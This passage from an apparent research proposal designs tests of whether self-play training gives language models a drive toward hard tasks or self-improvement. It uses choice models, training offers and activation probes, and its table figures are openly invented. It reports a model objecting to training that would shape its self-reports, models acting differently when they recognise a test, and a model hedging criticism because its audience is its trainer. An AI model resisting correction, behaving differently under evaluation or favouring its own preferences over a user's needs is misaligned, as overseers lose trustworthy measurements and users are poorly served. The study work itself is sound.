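None of the tests should use the proposer's or the solver's prompt. In the free-choice test, the model picks between a hard task and an easy one, on the same topic and of about the same length, with the same reward or no reward for either. Difficulty has to be relative to the model being tested. For instance, it might solve the hard task half the time and the easy one 95 percent of the time.

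*Social Priors* (2026) shows each pair in both orders and lets the model opt out, and both precautions are worth copying. Absolute Zero models refuse less than they did before training, so without an opt-out, the drop in refusals could be mistaken for a preference for hard work.

Choices can be analysed with the kind of model that Wang and colleagues fit to theirs, extended to cover difficulty and learning. Let $D$ be how often the model fails at a task and $L$ how much an identical copy gains from training on it. Then the log-odds of choosing task A over task B are

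$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \alpha + \beta_D\,(D_A - D_B) + \beta_L\,(L_A - L_B)$$

where $\alpha$ is a bias toward whichever task comes first. A drive toward difficulty gives a positive $\beta_D$. A drive toward self-improvement gives a positive $\beta_L$, provided that the model knows what it would learn, so the prompt should state the copy's gain. The task pairs must include hard tasks that teach little and easy ones that teach a lot, or $\beta_D$ and $\beta_L$ can't be told apart.

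The second test makes the hard option worse for a user. For example, a user might want a bug fixed before a release that afternoon, when using a standard library function would take a minute and writing a custom algorithm would take two hours. *Social Priors* varies whether a task benefits a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. If self-play made the model choose the hard option more often only when nobody needed the result, the model would have a real preference for hard tasks but would put the user's interests first. If the drive were stronger, the model would choose the hard option more often even when that was worse for the user. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview ranks tasks differently by preference and by helpfulness, so the model's choices need to be measured separately when a user needs the result and when nobody does.

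In the third test, researchers offer the model more training. Acceptance alone would be weak evidence of a drive. In interviews with Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 accepted modification through continued training, although it objected to training that would shape its reports about itself. It also remarked in about 94 percent of its responses that it might answer positively only because of its training. A better measure is what the model gives up to get more training. Researchers could let it divide 100 training steps between itself and an equally able model, or trade a task it likes for a session of practice, and then carry out the training.

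In the fourth test, researchers give the model problems with a known short solution and ask for the simplest answer that works. They measure how much longer or more elaborate its answers are than before self-play. This test mainly detects a pull toward difficulty, but a general habit of writing long answers would produce the same result, so it is evidence only when combined with the other tests.

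### What each hypothesis predicts

The figures in this table are invented. They give the percentage of free choices that go to the hard task, except in the last column, which gives the share of training steps that the shared-weight model assigns to itself. The untrained model scores 50 on both.

| Hypothesis | Shared weights | Proposer copy | Solver copy | Solve-only or fixed curriculum | Paid by another model's results | Steps assigned to itself |
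|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-bound skills only | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Practice at solving changes choices | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Proposing teaches a preference for difficulty | 65 | 65 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Unified disposition | 70 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

The proposer copy has had the same kind of reward for setting hard tasks as the shared-weight model, but it has never practised solving them. If it chooses hard tasks as often as the shared-weight model does, then proposing created the preference, and sharing weights only determined which network has it. If setting and solving its own tasks gives the shared-weight model a unified disposition, that model should have a stronger drive than either copy, and the drive should favour its own improvement over another model's.

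Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the untrained model picks the hard task 50 percent of the time, the fixed-curriculum model 60 percent and the shared-weight model 66 percent. Practice on the tasks would then account for ten points of the sixteen-point increase, and the proposer's updates for the other six. How much those six points mean depends on how much the results vary between repeated training runs. If the standard deviation across runs is 4 points and each version has five runs, the standard error of the difference is $4\sqrt{2/5} \approx 2.5$ points. A six-point difference would then be suggestive, though a two-point difference would be noise. Asking each model thousands more questions wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

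### Ability, imitation and awareness of the test

Self-play makes models more capable, and Anthropic found that the link between a task's difficulty and whether a model chooses it appears to grow with capability. A puzzle that the model solved half the time before training may be easy for it afterwards, so a model that always picks tasks it expects to finish would seem to have developed a preference for harder ones. Measuring difficulty by each model's own solve rate removes this effect.

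More capable models choose more decisively, which can be mistaken for a new drive. Wang and colleagues found that both the strength and the consistency of preferences rise with capability. Suppose a model leans slightly toward hard tasks, with log-odds of 0.4, so it picks the hard task 60 percent of the time. If its choices become half as random, the log-odds double to 0.8 and it picks the hard task 69 percent of the time, though its underlying preference hasn't changed. Researchers could check for this by measuring unrelated preferences, such as the one against tedious work. If the log-odds for those grow by the same factor, the extra hard choices aren't evidence of a new drive.

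Weak models bring the opposite difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested 20 models on two main sets of choices. Six models on one set and seven on the other had such a strong position bias that they would pick the same position at least 76 percent of the time when two tasks were equally attractive. Most open self-play experiments use small models, which may choose this erratically. A pilot study should confirm that the untrained model has stable choices before anyone pays for dozens of training runs.

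A before-and-after comparison doesn't rule out imitation of human text, because self-play might strengthen an ambitious character the model can already imitate without teaching it to pursue anything new. The tests should therefore show the tasks themselves and avoid words like "challenging" or "ambitious", which can prompt the model to play such a character. They should also include hard tasks with no prestige, such as untangling a badly kept spreadsheet. A model that picks research mathematics but avoids an equally difficult spreadsheet task is more likely to be imitating a type of person than seeking difficulty. If self-play produced a persistent imitation that held up across all the tests, it would still meet the behavioural definition of a drive, and imitation would explain where that drive came from.

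A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Wang and colleagues think this threatens their results less than most, because the models must do the work they choose and few of the choices have an obvious right answer. That defence is weaker here because an offer of self-improvement is unusual in a prompt, and both an ambitious model and a cautious one could guess what the researchers hope to see. Mythos 5.1 told its interviewers that it would hedge criticism of Anthropic more because "the audience is also the trainer".

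Researchers can hide the free-choice test in ordinary work. For example, they could give a coding agent twenty bugs of equal priority and enough time to fix ten, then record which ones it fixes. Offers of training are much harder to disguise, so a result that appears only in tests with such offers deserves less weight.

### Looking for one direction in both roles

Behaviour alone may not show whether one tendency governs the proposer and the solver or two separate ones happen to agree. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, developed a method that could help. They first rated thousands of tasks by how often a model chose them. Then they fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity $x$ that predicts the rating:

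$$\hat\mu = w^\top x + b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the model's internal activity. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated at 0.87 with the actual ratings. Gilg and colleagues also added this direction to the activity while the model read one of two tasks and subtracted it while the model read the other. As they went from strongly subtracting the direction on a task to strongly adding it, the model went from choosing that task about 1 percent of the time to 99 percent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

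In a self-play model, researchers could fit such a probe to free choices between easy and hard tasks, made when the model is neither proposing nor solving puzzles. They would then add the probe's direction while the model proposes puzzles and see whether the puzzles get harder under a prompt that doesn't ask for difficulty. The solver doesn't choose its tasks, so they would let it skip puzzles and see whether adding the direction makes it skip fewer hard ones. If the same direction had both effects in the shared-weight model but not in the untrained or solve-only models, that would be good evidence that both roles use a preference that proposer training created or strengthened.

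The probe might instead detect a task's difficulty, which a solver can use whether or not it prefers hard tasks. Gilg and colleagues faced the same problem and changed the model's preferences without changing the tasks. When they told the model in a prompt that it adored cheese, it chose tasks about cheese more often and the probe's scores for those tasks rose. Here, the prompt would make the model prefer easy tasks. If the probe's direction represents preference, its scores for easy tasks should then rise, but if it represents difficulty, the scores should stay the same.

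Characters with different preferences can share a direction that encodes preference. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil character whose task ratings had a slightly negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the ordinary assistant. The probe trained on the assistant still weakly predicted the evil character's ratings, with a correlation of 0.24, and adding the probe's direction still controlled that character's choices. The two characters therefore shared some of the machinery behind their different preferences. A proposer and a solver could also share a direction while preferring different tasks, so the direction would support a unified disposition only if it ranked hard tasks above easy ones in both roles and in ordinary use.
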